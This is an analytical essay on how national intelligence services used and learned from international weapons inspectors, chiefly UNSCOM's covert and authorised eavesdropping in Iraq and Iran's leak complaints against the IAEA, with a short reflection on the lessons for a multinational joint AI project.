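# Intelligence Services and International Inspectors: UNSCOM, the IAEA and the Case of a Joint AI Project

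## What UNSCOM and the IAEA are and what information they hold

International weapons inspectors visit a state's factories, laboratories and military sites to check whether it is keeping a promise about weapons. They must learn a great deal that the state would rather keep private, and foreign intelligence services want much of the same information. This overlap has caused the most trouble for two bodies. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible from 1991 to 1999 for eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and American and allied intelligence services used it to collect their own information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Iran says that its confidential data reach its enemies, and the agency's confidential reports regularly appear in the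 press. A joint AI project, meaning a laboratory that several states jointly own, staff and govern to develop advanced AI, would probably have the same problem. None exists, so the evidence has to come from institutions like these two.

### UNSCOM

UNSCOM was part of the settlement of the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council passed *Resolution 687 (1991)* on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one (Cuba), with two abstentions. The resolution made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq's acceptance of a list of demands. Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the factories and research behind them. The Council cited Iraq's past use of chemical weapons, its threats to use them again, its missile attacks, and "reports in the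 hands of Member States" that it had tried to acquire material for nuclear weapons. The case against Iraq therefore included information from governments from the start.

Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held. The new commission would then inspect the locations Iraq declared and any others the commission designated. The ban on Iraqi exports would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required of it on weapons, so Iraq had a very large stake in the inspectors' conclusions.

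The IAEA was to take custody of Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material, inspect nuclear sites and oversee their dismantling. UNSCOM kept the power to designate additional sites, including nuclear ones. In resolution 715 of October 1991, the UN Security Council confirmed that UNSCOM would continue to choose these sites and the overflights. Inspectors rely most on outside intelligence when deciding where to look beyond the declared sites, and UNSCOM made that decision for all of Iraq's weapons programmes.

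The Council expected a short job. It allowed 45 days to draw up a plan and another 45 to carry it out, so UNSCOM had little reason to recruit a career staff or buy aircraft, and it borrowed instead. According to Ewen Buchanan, who joined UNSCOM in 1995 and became its spokesman, governments supplied the professional staff (called loaned staff here) and went on paying them (interview for the Yale-UN Oral History, 2001). The UN paid salaries only to support staff such as accountants, travel clerks and secretaries. An inspector from the British army stayed on the army's payroll and got roughly $100 a day from the UN for hotels and local costs. Buchanan had already left the British Foreign Office when UNSCOM asked it to find somebody, but the Foreign Office offered him the post and paid his salary.

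Governments also supplied equipment. Germany provided helicopters, Britain computers, France protective suits and gas masks, and the United States laboratory equipment. From August 1991 the United States also flew a U-2 high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft for UNSCOM, and American analysts studied the pictures. UNSCOM sent samples to national laboratories abroad for difficult chemical analysis. Three of them examined fragments of Iraqi missile warheads in 1998, and all found chemicals that did not fit Iraq's account of what the warheads had held.

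UNSCOM was short of money for years. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led it until 1997, complained that he had expected to run an organisation but spent much of his time raising funds. UNSCOM first relied on frozen Iraqi assets, about $60 million of which came through the United States, and then on gifts, mainly from the Gulf states. From 1996 it received 0.8 percent of the proceeds of Iraq's supervised oil sales. Buchanan puts its cash costs at about $30 million a year, excluding the salaries that governments paid. This low figure partly reflects how much UNSCOM depended on resources supplied by others.

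UNSCOM also depended on governments for information. Its own account of its work, circulated by the ambassadors of Slovenia and the Netherlands in Türk and van Walsum's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), lists five activities: analysing Iraq's declarations, inspecting sites, interviewing Iraqi personnel, seeking Iraqi documents, and obtaining information from member states, which the Council had required them to give. UNSCOM concedes in the same account that Iraq substantially misled it for its first four years. It had reported favourably on Iraq's compliance, largely because it took Iraqi declarations at face value. In August 1995, Lieutenant General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, left the country. UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents and had to revise its earlier conclusions. After that, nobody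 could seriously propose that inspectors rely on what Iraq chose to tell them, and the search for hidden material took them much closer to Iraq's security services.

### The IAEA

Unlike UNSCOM, the IAEA is a permanent agency with a founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956. A Board of Governors, made up of member states, appoints a Director General for four years. The Director General hires the staff, who work under the agency's own regulations on pay and dismissal. Members share the administrative budget, which covers inspections, on a fixed scale, and the agency may also accept voluntary contributions. Under the Statute, members "should" give the agency any information they judge helpful to it, which is a much looser requirement than the demand that states assist UNSCOM.

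The IAEA's inspections normally rest on agreements with the states concerned. Under these agreements the agency applies safeguards, a system of declarations, inspections, cameras and sampling. Most of the agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. The template gives the inspected state a good deal of control. The agency needs the state's consent for each inspector it assigns, and the state may also object later, although the Board can take up repeated refusals. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to the "strategic points" that the two sides have agreed on. Access to anything more requires consultation and, in general, further agreement.

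In Iraq after 1991, the IAEA worked under Security Council orders that Iraq had to accept unconditionally. Ordinarily the agency depends on a state's cooperation, which can be fragile, as in Iran. Iran suspended cooperation under a law of July 2025, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that the Bushehr power plant is the only Iranian facility the agency has inspected since June 2025. Iran still says that it is obliged to allow inspections and that it will resume them when conditions permit.

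### The duties of international staff

Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or accept orders from any government or other outside authority, and they must avoid conduct that might reflect on their position as international officials. The article also commits member states to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff. A United Nations repertory of practice under the Charter describes staff independence as a continuing responsibility.

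UNSCOM's loaned staff fit this scheme badly. Both halves of the article refer to "staff", but the text leaves open whether that includes an expert whom a defence ministry has lent and still pays. Even if it does, the expert's salary and next promotion would still come from the ministry, so the expert would have reason to keep its interests in mind without being instructed to.

Article VII of the IAEA Statute repeats the rule almost word for word and also forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. The Director General swears in the IAEA's *Oath of Office* not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

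Under paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the agency owes the inspected state a duty of confidentiality. It must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may not publish what it learns in carrying out the agreement, or communicate it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board of Governors, and to staff members who need it for their safeguards work, but only as far as the agency's job requires. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree.

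The exception for the Board matters because the Board's members are governments, some of them adversaries of the inspected state, and because the reports that journalists obtain are the ones written for the Board. Resolution 687 has no counterpart to paragraph 5, and nothing in it obliges UNSCOM to withhold from other states what it learned about Iraq.

### What an intelligence service would want

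Even a single plant's IAEA file would help anyone planning to bomb or sabotage the plant. Under INFCIRC/153, the state must supply the plant's purpose, capacity and geographic location, the general layout of its important equipment, and the form, location and flow of its nuclear material. It must also say who is responsible for the nuclear material accounts and give notice of planned operations, including the dates when the operator will take inventory. Inspectors add their own measurements, samples and surveillance records. INFCIRC/153 limits the risk by allowing the agency to ask only for the minimum it needs and by letting a state insist that inspectors study its most sensitive designs on its own premises, without taking copies to Vienna.

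UNSCOM held that it, not Iraq, should judge which documents were relevant. It had the right to move anywhere in the country without notice and to copy records. From interviews, it learned which scientists and officials had run the weapons programmes and what each of them knew. Their names are valuable to an intelligence service that hopes to recruit or kill them.

The search for concealed weapons produced the most sensitive material. Buchanan recalled that by late 1995 or early 1996 UNSCOM had understood that the people hiding things from it were mostly in the security and intelligence services and the Special Republican Guard, "the same organizations that controlled the security of the state, the president". To find out how Iraq moved and guarded weapons documents, inspectors had to learn how those organisations communicated, who gave their orders and how they protected buildings. UNSCOM's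 methods came to include eavesdropping. An outside intelligence service interested in Saddam Hussein's survival would have wanted the same information. Iraq was so anxious about its leader's residences that in February 1998 the UN agreed special procedures with it for inspecting eight presidential sites, which the Security Council endorsed in resolution 1154. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, a collection of the resolutions, includes the text.

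Even a site's location can be valuable information. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. The bombing of Iran began that day, The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA and asked that information on the programme not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", the Associated Press reports. The complaint does not prove a breach by the agency, but it is understandable from a state in Iran's position.

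### Four ways in which information reaches a state

Buchanan corrected his interviewer for using the word "intelligence", which to him implied illegitimate gathering. UNSCOM spoke of "information", which it had the right to collect, and called its analysts the Information Assessment Unit. The name matters less than who approved the collection and for what purpose, since a U-2 photograph is the same under either name.

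| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised collection | Intelligence gathering that the head of the inspection body approved for the body's own purpose | A U-2 photographs a suspected missile site at UNSCOM's request |
| Collection under cover | Intelligence gathering by a state through the body's staff or equipment without the knowledge of its head | An engineer posing as a UN technician installs a listening device for the CIA |
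| By-product | Information of use to a state that comes out of authorised collection although the body did not seek it | A team looking for weapons documents notes how the president's guards change shifts |
| Leak | Disclosure of confidential information by someone who was entitled to hold it | A diplomat shows a reporter a confidential IAEA report |

The rules treat these cases very unevenly. Article 100 forbids collection under cover most plainly, at least where the person involved counts as staff. A by-product may involve no misconduct, because the inspector did the assigned job and the government that lent the inspector learned something incidentally. Leaks by IAEA employees violate the Statute, but its secrecy clause covers only the Director General and the staff, so it does not apply to a national delegate who passes on a report. The boundary between authorised collection and collection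 under cover is the hardest to police, because a single antenna can serve both. The difference depends on whether the head of the body knew about the collection, which the inspected state cannot reliably find out.

### Dates

- **3 April 1991:** The Security Council adopts resolution 687, which creates UNSCOM and gives the IAEA the nuclear work in Iraq.
- **August 1995:** Hussein Kamal leaves Iraq, and UNSCOM obtains a large cache of weapons documents.
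- **December 1998:** UNSCOM withdraws its inspectors, and the United States and Britain begin bombing Iraq within hours.
- **January 1999:** Press reports describe American use of UNSCOM for spying.
- **December 1999:** The Security Council replaces UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, under resolution 1284.
- **13 June 2025:** A twelve-day Israeli and American bombing campaign against Iran begins.
- **July 2025:** Iran enacts the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.
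- **28 February 2026:** The United States and Israel attack Iran again and kill its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.
- **September 2026:** The IAEA Board refers Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years.
- **13 November 2026:** The IAEA circulates a confidential report on Iran to its member states. The Associated Press sees it the same day, and so does Reuters, which publishes *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

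## Three views of intelligence services and inspectors

The argument about UNSCOM became public on 6 January 1999, when The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that its inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on the forces guarding Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM had left Iraq three weeks earlier, and the Security Council was deeply divided over what the UN should do there next. Governments, UN officials and former inspectors now had to say publicly how inspectors and intelligence services could properly help each other. Iraq said, as Iran does today, that inspection gave strong states an opening to spy. The Clinton administration and some former inspectors replied that nobody finds hidden weapons without intelligence services, and that those services will learn things for themselves in the process. Others, especially at the UN, wanted inspectors to use intelligence while staying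 independent of the governments that supplied it.

### Inspection as an opening for spies

Lippman and Goshko (1999) report in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that Iraq had long called UNSCOM a tool of American intelligence that gathered information unrelated to weapons. In September 1998 Iraq circulated a letter in the Security Council about Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marine Corps who had led UNSCOM's search for concealed weapons. According to Iraq, Ritter had taken part in 28 inspection teams, which had visited 475 sites and found no hidden weapons. Iraq also listed what inspectors had examined, implying that they had come for something other than weapons: maps of troop movements, encryption methods, telecommunications networks, the duty files of special military units, and correspondence in the files of security officers.

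Ritter heard these charges in an interview that October, the Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998), and did not deny them. "Every one of these things is true," he said, though he complained that Iraq had left out the context. He explained the empty sites by saying that guards had stopped his teams at gunpoint, or had kept them outside for six to eight hours while others cleared the building. But he added that he had sometimes sent teams to places where he knew there was nothing, to watch how Iraqi security reacted. That helps Iraq's case more than Ritter seems to have noticed, because Iraq would have found it very hard to tell an inspection staged to observe its security services from espionage.

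The reasoning behind Iraq's complaint does not depend on Iraq's honesty. An inspection body without its own aircraft or analysts borrows them from the states that have the most, and in Iraq's case those states had just fought a war against it. The inspected state cannot see what happens to a photograph or interview note after it leaves the country, so its one sure protection is to restrict access, which it controls. Iraq applied this reasoning well beyond weapons sites. In January 1999 it asked the UN to replace the British and American nationals in the humanitarian programme, but the UN's legal counsel refused to make nationality a reason for moving staff, according to the United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1999). Russia sympathised with the general suspicion. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief* reports that the Russian ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, suggested the newspaper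 reports had justified Moscow's distrust of Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus as head of UNSCOM.

Iranian officials have widened the charge. In July 2025, the month of the law suspending cooperation, Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the parliament's national security commission, said espionage was taking place "under the cover of international inspections". He claimed that guards had found microchips in inspectors' shoes. He also claimed that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, had given Iran's confidential reports to Israel, and that Iranian intelligence had since recovered them there among nearly 10 million documents. He complained that the agency was asking about three sites based on papers Israel had stolen, and that confidential Iranian information had reached the press before the agency had discussed it in its own meetings. Nabavian said Iran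 had evidence, but he gave none in the remarks reported in IFP News' *Iranian MP*.

The foreign ministry makes a more careful argument, which concerns leaks. On 15 November 2026, two days after reporters obtained the agency's latest confidential report, the ministry's spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei blamed American and European pressure for repeated early leaks to Western media. He called the leaks a structural and intentional flaw in how the agency is run. *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds Iran's wider complaint that others use the IAEA to create stories of an Iranian threat and so justify resolutions against Iran. On this account, a leak can harm Iran without revealing anything that would help a bomber, because it shapes opinion before Iran can answer.

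Unlike the other complaints, Nabavian's complaint about the Israeli papers concerns information going into the agency. He objected because Israel does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Israel does belong to the IAEA, however, and members may give the agency information. If inspectors had to ignore anything from a state's enemies, they would lose the sources with the strongest reasons to look. But if they ignored nothing, they would have to worry much more about forgery, which is probably the stronger part of Nabavian's point.

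Iraq and Iran are right to restrict inspectors only if information from inspections reaches their enemies and does harm unconnected with banned weapons, and if the restrictions prevent this without sheltering a weapons programme. Iraq fails the second condition because it concealed the large-scale production of biological agents until 1995. Outsiders can hardly judge Iran's case, because its restrictions also keep out the people who would check. A state can also protect secrets without stopping inspections. At the Iraqi defence ministry in March 1998, Ritter agreed to keep his inspectors out of the minister's office and to send only three into another sensitive area. The risk of spying is not a good enough reason to refuse such arrangements.

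### Intelligence as a necessity

Robert Gallucci, an American diplomat, helped draft resolution 687 and then became UNSCOM's first deputy chairman. In the Yale-UN Oral History's *Robert Gallucci* (1998), he recalled knowing from intelligence, before the inspections began, that Iraq's nuclear declaration was false. Without intelligence, he said, there was "no way to know where to go". He concluded that if the UN took on missions like this one, it would have to find ways to work with intelligence services, even though many people in the UN would probably find this unacceptable.

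Gallucci made this argument most fully in October 2002, when the Security Council was debating new inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* records his remarks at a Washington press conference, which he directed mostly at Paris and Moscow. Iraq was a special case, he said, because inspections there were a contest in which one side hid things and the other looked for them, not a cooperative arrangement. Iraq could not object that inspections compromised its sovereignty after it had invaded Kuwait. The inspectors also needed experts in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, who are much rarer than chemists, biologists and nuclear engineers. Such experts work for governments and sometimes for intelligence services, and he asked for "a certain amount of maturity" about this. In his view, using governments' intelligence helped an international organisation inspect a state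 that had broken international law, and did not compromise the organisation.

Gallucci's best example is from September 1991. Inspectors surrounded a building before dawn, searched it and found information on nuclear weapons design, although Iraq had denied having a nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials took much of the material back by force. The next day the inspectors carried documents on their bodies, and a four-day standoff in a car park followed. Gallucci regarded the operation as a model of the constructive use of intelligence. He later asked whether the American government would declassify the story, but it would not.

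This is a strong argument for giving inspectors intelligence, but it is much weaker on what the services learn from inspectors. Gallucci remembered that the American services were at first unwilling to tell UNSCOM anything sensitive, but were interested in debriefing inspectors who came back from Iraq. He and his colleagues needed two or three months to change this. When Sutterlin, the interviewer, asked him about spies on the teams, Gallucci said that UNSCOM had asked governments for expertise and had never received anyone without it. He conceded that UNSCOM probably would not have known if an expert had an intelligence background. But a competent chemist can also report to an intelligence service, so his answer does not refute Iraq's charge.

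On 6 January 1999 Clinton administration officials acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors and described it as a by-product of their mission. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said that to his understanding the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko pointed out at the time that this wording left open the possibility that an operation to find weapons had also produced information Washington wanted for other reasons. A day later officials confirmed that the United States had monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, as Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*.

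The defence rested on an overlap between the services that hid weapons and those that guarded the president, which Buchanan, UNSCOM's spokesman, also described. One official told Barton Gellman, in *UNSCOM colluded with US*, that nobody could separate the two when gathering intelligence. They even used the same encrypted radio frequencies. Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both Ekeus and Butler, later described the same overlap to the Washington File (2002). If this is right, any serious search for the weapons, whoever carried it out, would have revealed something about Saddam Hussein's protection. Officials therefore called the additional information a bonus within UNSCOM's mandate, and one called it "a kind of windfall".

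They could also point to some consent. Ekeus had approved the eavesdropping, and he said that in early 1997 he had warned members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might also yield information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein. Officials added that the material Washington kept was of little use against the Iraqi government. One policymaker complained that attacking UNSCOM was "shooting the messenger", since the real problem was Iraq's refusal to comply. In the U.S. Department of State's *Off-Camera Daily Press Briefing* (1999), the deputy spokesman, James Foley, denied that the affair undercut American policy and said that the reality was more prosaic than the word "intelligence" suggested.

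This defence lost much of its force in March 1999, when Gellman (1999) reported another American eavesdropping operation, hidden in UNSCOM's equipment without the knowledge of its head. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that the operation was designed to gather information outside UNSCOM's mandate, which makes it deliberate covert collection rather than a by-product. The officials who spoke to Gellman said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and accepted it because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely. One added that Washington had not wanted to depend on "a multinational body that might or might not continue to operate". Rubin would neither confirm nor deny the operation, but said that Iraq was unique because other arms control arrangements are voluntary, and that nobody need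 treat UNSCOM as a precedent. By his reasoning, the risk to arms control is acceptable only where a state has been forced to accept inspectors.

Ritter admitted more than anyone in Washington did. He said there was "no doubt" that inspectors had learned a great deal that had nothing to do with arms control but that governments would have found valuable. He blamed Iraq, saying it had forced UNSCOM to investigate its elite military units by choosing to use them to hide weapons. He said that, as a precaution, he had written no general reports on this material and had shared the details only with the chairman and, where the chairman authorised it, with Israeli, American and British experts.

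Ritter thought the American government wanted to run the inspections itself, and that by the summer of 1998 it was holding them back to avoid a confrontation it was unwilling to back with force. This was his grievance, not how much intelligence Washington had taken. He resigned publicly that August. He also accused the United States of pressing Britain and Israel to leave the eavesdropping operation so that it could control the results. American officials answered that Ekeus and Butler had feared for the safety of inspectors carrying the equipment, and that Washington had cut off Ritter personally, not UNSCOM. Even people who accepted the by-product disagreed about who should control it. Ritter's position was also partisan. He said that every inspector lent by a government gave it private briefings, Russians and French included, and that "you didn't mind it when the government's on your side".

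Accepting the by-product as an acceptable trade-off requires believing that the state really is hiding weapons, that inspectors cannot find them by gentler means, and that the collection serves the inspectors' purpose and has their chief's approval. There was good evidence of concealment in the early 1990s, but the case was weaker later. In October 1998 Ritter was certain that Iraq still held a large part of what it had wanted to keep. After the 2003 invasion David Kay, who had led nuclear inspections in 1991 and then the American-led search for weapons, told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong". SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* opens with that remark. Iraq had lied for years, but its lies turned out to be poor evidence of what it still had.

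Not every success depended on eavesdropping. Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons inspector in 1995, told the same 2002 press conference how UNSCOM had exposed the biological programme. Western suppliers reported that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the food bacteria grow on, in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons. Iraq claimed that the missing 17 tons had gone to hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and the medium had arrived in drums far too large for them. Iraqi officials eventually admitted to large-scale production. Inspectors needed outside information for this, and Ritter says they obtained such trade data through private contacts inside governments, but those governments learned nothing about Saddam Hussein's bodyguards from it.

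### Intelligence without dependence

Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, ran the IAEA until 1997 and then led UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, in the months before the 2003 war. He made his case afterwards in a speech at the University of Edinburgh. In *International inspections are now more vital than ever*, he argued that international inspection had proved more reliable than national intelligence. Inspectors reported to the whole Security Council, so they were not carried away by any single government's thinking. Independence matters in this argument mainly because it makes inspectors more accurate. Blix accepted that they have no worldwide system for monitoring communications and no agents in ports, but said they can go anywhere on the ground to confirm or dispel a suspicion. He favoured inspection "supported by - but not remote controlled by" national authorities, including intelligence services.

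The events of 2003 are good evidence for Blix's view, since the governments with the largest intelligence services were wrong about Iraq's weapons. The evidence from before 1991 is less favourable. The IAEA, which Blix then led, was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq built a secret weapons programme under the agency's nose, as Ritter remarked. Independent inspectors who know only what a state tells them can also be badly wrong, which is a reason to accept all of Blix's formula, including the part about support.

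Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General in 1999, had a more political worry. His confidants told Gellman in January that he had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that Washington had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. One adviser said that the UN could not be "party to an operation to overthrow one of its member-states". Annan rejected their account the same day. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999) said that he had "no evidence of any kind", only rumours, and that Butler had categorically denied the allegations to him. It added that the charges, if true, would damage disarmament work "in Iraq and elsewhere".

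Both versions came from people with interests to protect. Some of the confidants acknowledged that Annan was trying to pressure Butler to resign, though his office denied it. Lippman and Goshko's sources said that Annan could not speak openly because he did not want a breach with the Clinton administration. What he knew therefore remains uncertain. In both versions, he feared that any state, not just Iraq, would have less reason to admit inspectors if it believed they served its enemies. His spokesman, Fred Eckhard, told reporters that the credibility of UN disarmament worldwide rested on "integrity, impartiality and professionalism".

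Asked whether Ritter's regular meetings with Israeli and American agents had compromised UNSCOM's neutrality, Eckhard said no, because the Security Council had called on all member states to assist. So the UN accepted help from governments but objected to serving them. UNSCOM's two chairmen took the same position. Butler told Gellman that he had always insisted on assistance "strictly related to our disarmament mandate". When he heard of the hidden operation in March, he said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". Tucker wanted governments to give the next inspectors far more intelligence, but he thought that American "piggybacking" had helped to lose UNSCOM the public relations war.

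The Security Council had meanwhile asked a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, how to resume work in Iraq. In March 1999 the panel recommended a reinforced monitoring system and a one-way rule, under which an inspection body may receive intelligence from states but gives them none in return.

When inspectors work with intelligence services, information tends to flow both ways. UNSCOM took rolls of U-2 film to Israel because Israeli analysts were better at spotting mobile, hidden targets, and this meant showing them the pictures. Ritter worked through his findings on the Special Republican Guard with experts in three countries, and he accepted that the information reached their governments that way. An intelligence officer learns something about what an inspector knows even from the inspector's questions. An intelligence service that gets nothing back may also lose interest,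 or send only what suits it. After the United States took over the radio interception in 1998, UNSCOM could not tell whether it was receiving everything relevant, and American officials had to arrange a visit to the National Security Agency to calm its suspicions.

Blix's formula can work only if inspectors can check what governments give them, governments keep giving without getting anything in return, and the head of the inspection body knows what its own staff and equipment are doing. UNSCOM made some progress on checking. By Ritter's account, Washington almost ran some of the early inspections, and UNSCOM took charge of planning in 1992. It later brought in photo interpreters from other countries and obtained the U-2 film itself, so it no longer relied only on American readings of the pictures. But its chairmen evidently did not know everything its technicians were doing.

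### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and better evidence could settle some of it.

1. What did the intelligence services actually do? If they only kept what came out of authorised collection, the administration's defence is a reasonable one. If they also hid their own equipment among the inspectors' cameras, Iraq's complaint was largely correct. Ekeus doubted the story of hidden antennas, because he thought that Iraqi technicians, who were always dismantling the relay stations, would have found them.
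2. Does confidential information leak, and who leaks it? Iran blames the agency's management and its inspectors. If diplomats from member states are responsible, keeping inspectors out of Iranian plants would do little to stop the leaks.
3. Did spying end cooperation? Annan feared that it would. Gallucci's recollections suggest that Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the first months, long before the eavesdropping of 1996, in which case spying may have given it an excuse more than a reason.
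4. Does a one-way rule work in practice? It has to survive both the suppliers' wish for something in return and the inspectors' need to discuss what they have found.
5. Does any of this carry over to AI? Rubin's claim that Iraq was unique cuts both ways. States would enter a joint AI project by choice, and none would be under orders to disarm, so the plea of necessity would mostly fall away. The temptation would remain, because loaned staff might work close to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. If Ritter was right that every inspector lent by a government reported home, the members of such a project would have to expect the same of each other's staff.

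## What American and allied services did inside UNSCOM

American officials confirmed one eavesdropping operation in January 1999, and The Washington Post described another in March. Both began in 1996 and listened to Iraqi forces from inside the UN mission. In the first, inspectors carried radio scanners with the approval of Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman. This operation was part of a campaign that Scott Ritter called Shake the Tree, and it was authorised at least until the Americans took it over in 1998. In the second, American technicians hid antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. Ekeus and his successor, Richard Butler, say they knew nothing about it.

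### Before the scanners

Washington got information from UNSCOM by irregular routes from the first year. In 1991 American team leaders in Iraq reported straight to Washington, instead of leaving UNSCOM's headquarters in New York to decide what to tell governments. The United States could therefore learn a UN team's findings before UN officials did, though this was not collection under cover, since the Security Council had ordered the inspections and the team leaders hid no equipment. When American officials defended the scanner operation in 1999, they insisted that no Americans on the teams reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels, according to Lippman and Gellman. That had not been true in 1991, and UNSCOM was still borrowing its inspectors in much the same way.

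In his Yale-UN Oral History interview, Ritter recalled that the United States at first let only Americans see the satellite pictures it used to brief teams in Bahrain. He and others protested that a UN body could not work like that and threatened to do without the briefings. Washington gave in, he said, and UNSCOM then decided who needed to see the pictures, often including Russians and French.

CIA officers joined the teams as well. Ritter wrote in a new book, reported in Shenon's *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (1999), that the agency had begun placing people among the inspectors only a year after the Gulf War. He also wrote that he had planned some of the largest inspections with a senior CIA official who used an assumed name. In the American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (Frontline, 1999), Ritter called this man "Moe Dobbs" and praised his team as very professional. Its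 members were paramilitary specialists who knew how to operate in hostile territory. According to Ritter, Ekeus knew whom he was getting, although nobody talked about it.

In the interview published as Frontline's *Richard Butler*, Butler explained that UNSCOM would ask governments for a biologist, say, or two chemists, and like Gallucci he expected many of them to come from defence or intelligence agencies. Russia also sent a senior KGB officer who had previously served in New York, TIME reported in January 1999. Each recruit signed an agreement not to pass information to unauthorised people while working for UNSCOM, but Butler assumed that they briefed their governments when they went home. The presence of intelligence officers on a team is therefore poor evidence of a covert operation, because UNSCOM had asked for them, as it had for the scanners.

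### Shake the Tree

After Hussein Kamal left Iraq in August 1995, inspectors came to see that the units guarding the president were also hiding the weapons material. Ritter set out to make those units react while UNSCOM was watching. A team arrived at a site unannounced while a U-2 photographed the area and inspectors on the ground recorded Iraqi radio traffic. Analysts then compared the records, hoping to learn who had given the warning and what had been moved, so an inspection could be useful even if the building was empty.

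The scanners came out of Ritter's dealings with Israel. When UNSCOM started work in 1991, it asked some 185 governments for information on Iraq's weapons. About 35 answered, and Israel sent a three-page memorandum. Israel then gave its information to the United States, expecting Washington to pass it on. But American rules barred the government from releasing another country's intelligence unless American sources could confirm it, and Israel's sources were often different. According to Ritter, the material piled up in Washington, which gave UNSCOM a good reason to go to Israel directly.

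On a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter proposed that Israeli intelligence supply commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. These scanners step through radio frequencies and pick out the ones in use. Ekeus approved what UNSCOM called "special collection missions" in 1996, and inspectors soon had a map of the frequencies that Iraq's security forces used. They intercepted communications from several Iraqi organizations, including the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and the National Monitoring Directorate, the body that dealt with UNSCOM.

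The recordings contained what UNSCOM was looking for, including warnings to weapons facilities that inspectors were coming and orders to hide contraband. But the traffic was in code, and Iraqi speakers may also have used Arabic code words for people and equipment. Couriers carried the recordings to analysis centres in Israel, Britain and the United States, and by the time UNSCOM had a transcript, the convoy had long since left. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that the intercepts were useful for understanding how Iraq hid things but had not helped inspectors catch anyone at the time.

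Press accounts disagree on some details. The Boston Globe's first report, in a copy kept by the Global Policy Forum, said that inspectors in their Baghdad headquarters listened to radio, mobile phone and walkie-talkie conversations, and that British and Israeli analysts helped interpret them. Officials told The Washington Post that inspectors never had access to Iraqi communications as they happened. Both versions could be right if some of the traffic was not in code. The Globe also said that the United States supplied the scanners, and Frontline mentioned listening devices from the CIA, but the Post and TIME both traced the scanners to Israel. The Post's account is the most detailed and probably the best. Who supplied the scanners matters less than who approved their use, and Ekeus has not denied approving it.

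### The American takeover

By the end of 1997, Butler and his colleagues were worried that Iraqi guards would search an inspector and find the equipment, according to TIME. The British were also tired of going through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 percent of it useless. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the portable scanners with automatic devices that stayed in place.

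The new system ran without inspectors. Its devices monitored only the frequencies that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, had chosen. They sent the signals by satellite relay to the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, where computers searched them for key words. According to TIME, technicians from the NSA and the CIA disguised the devices as ordinary objects to hide them from Iraq, and agents of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, went to Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team to install them. Butler knew about the operation and received its results.

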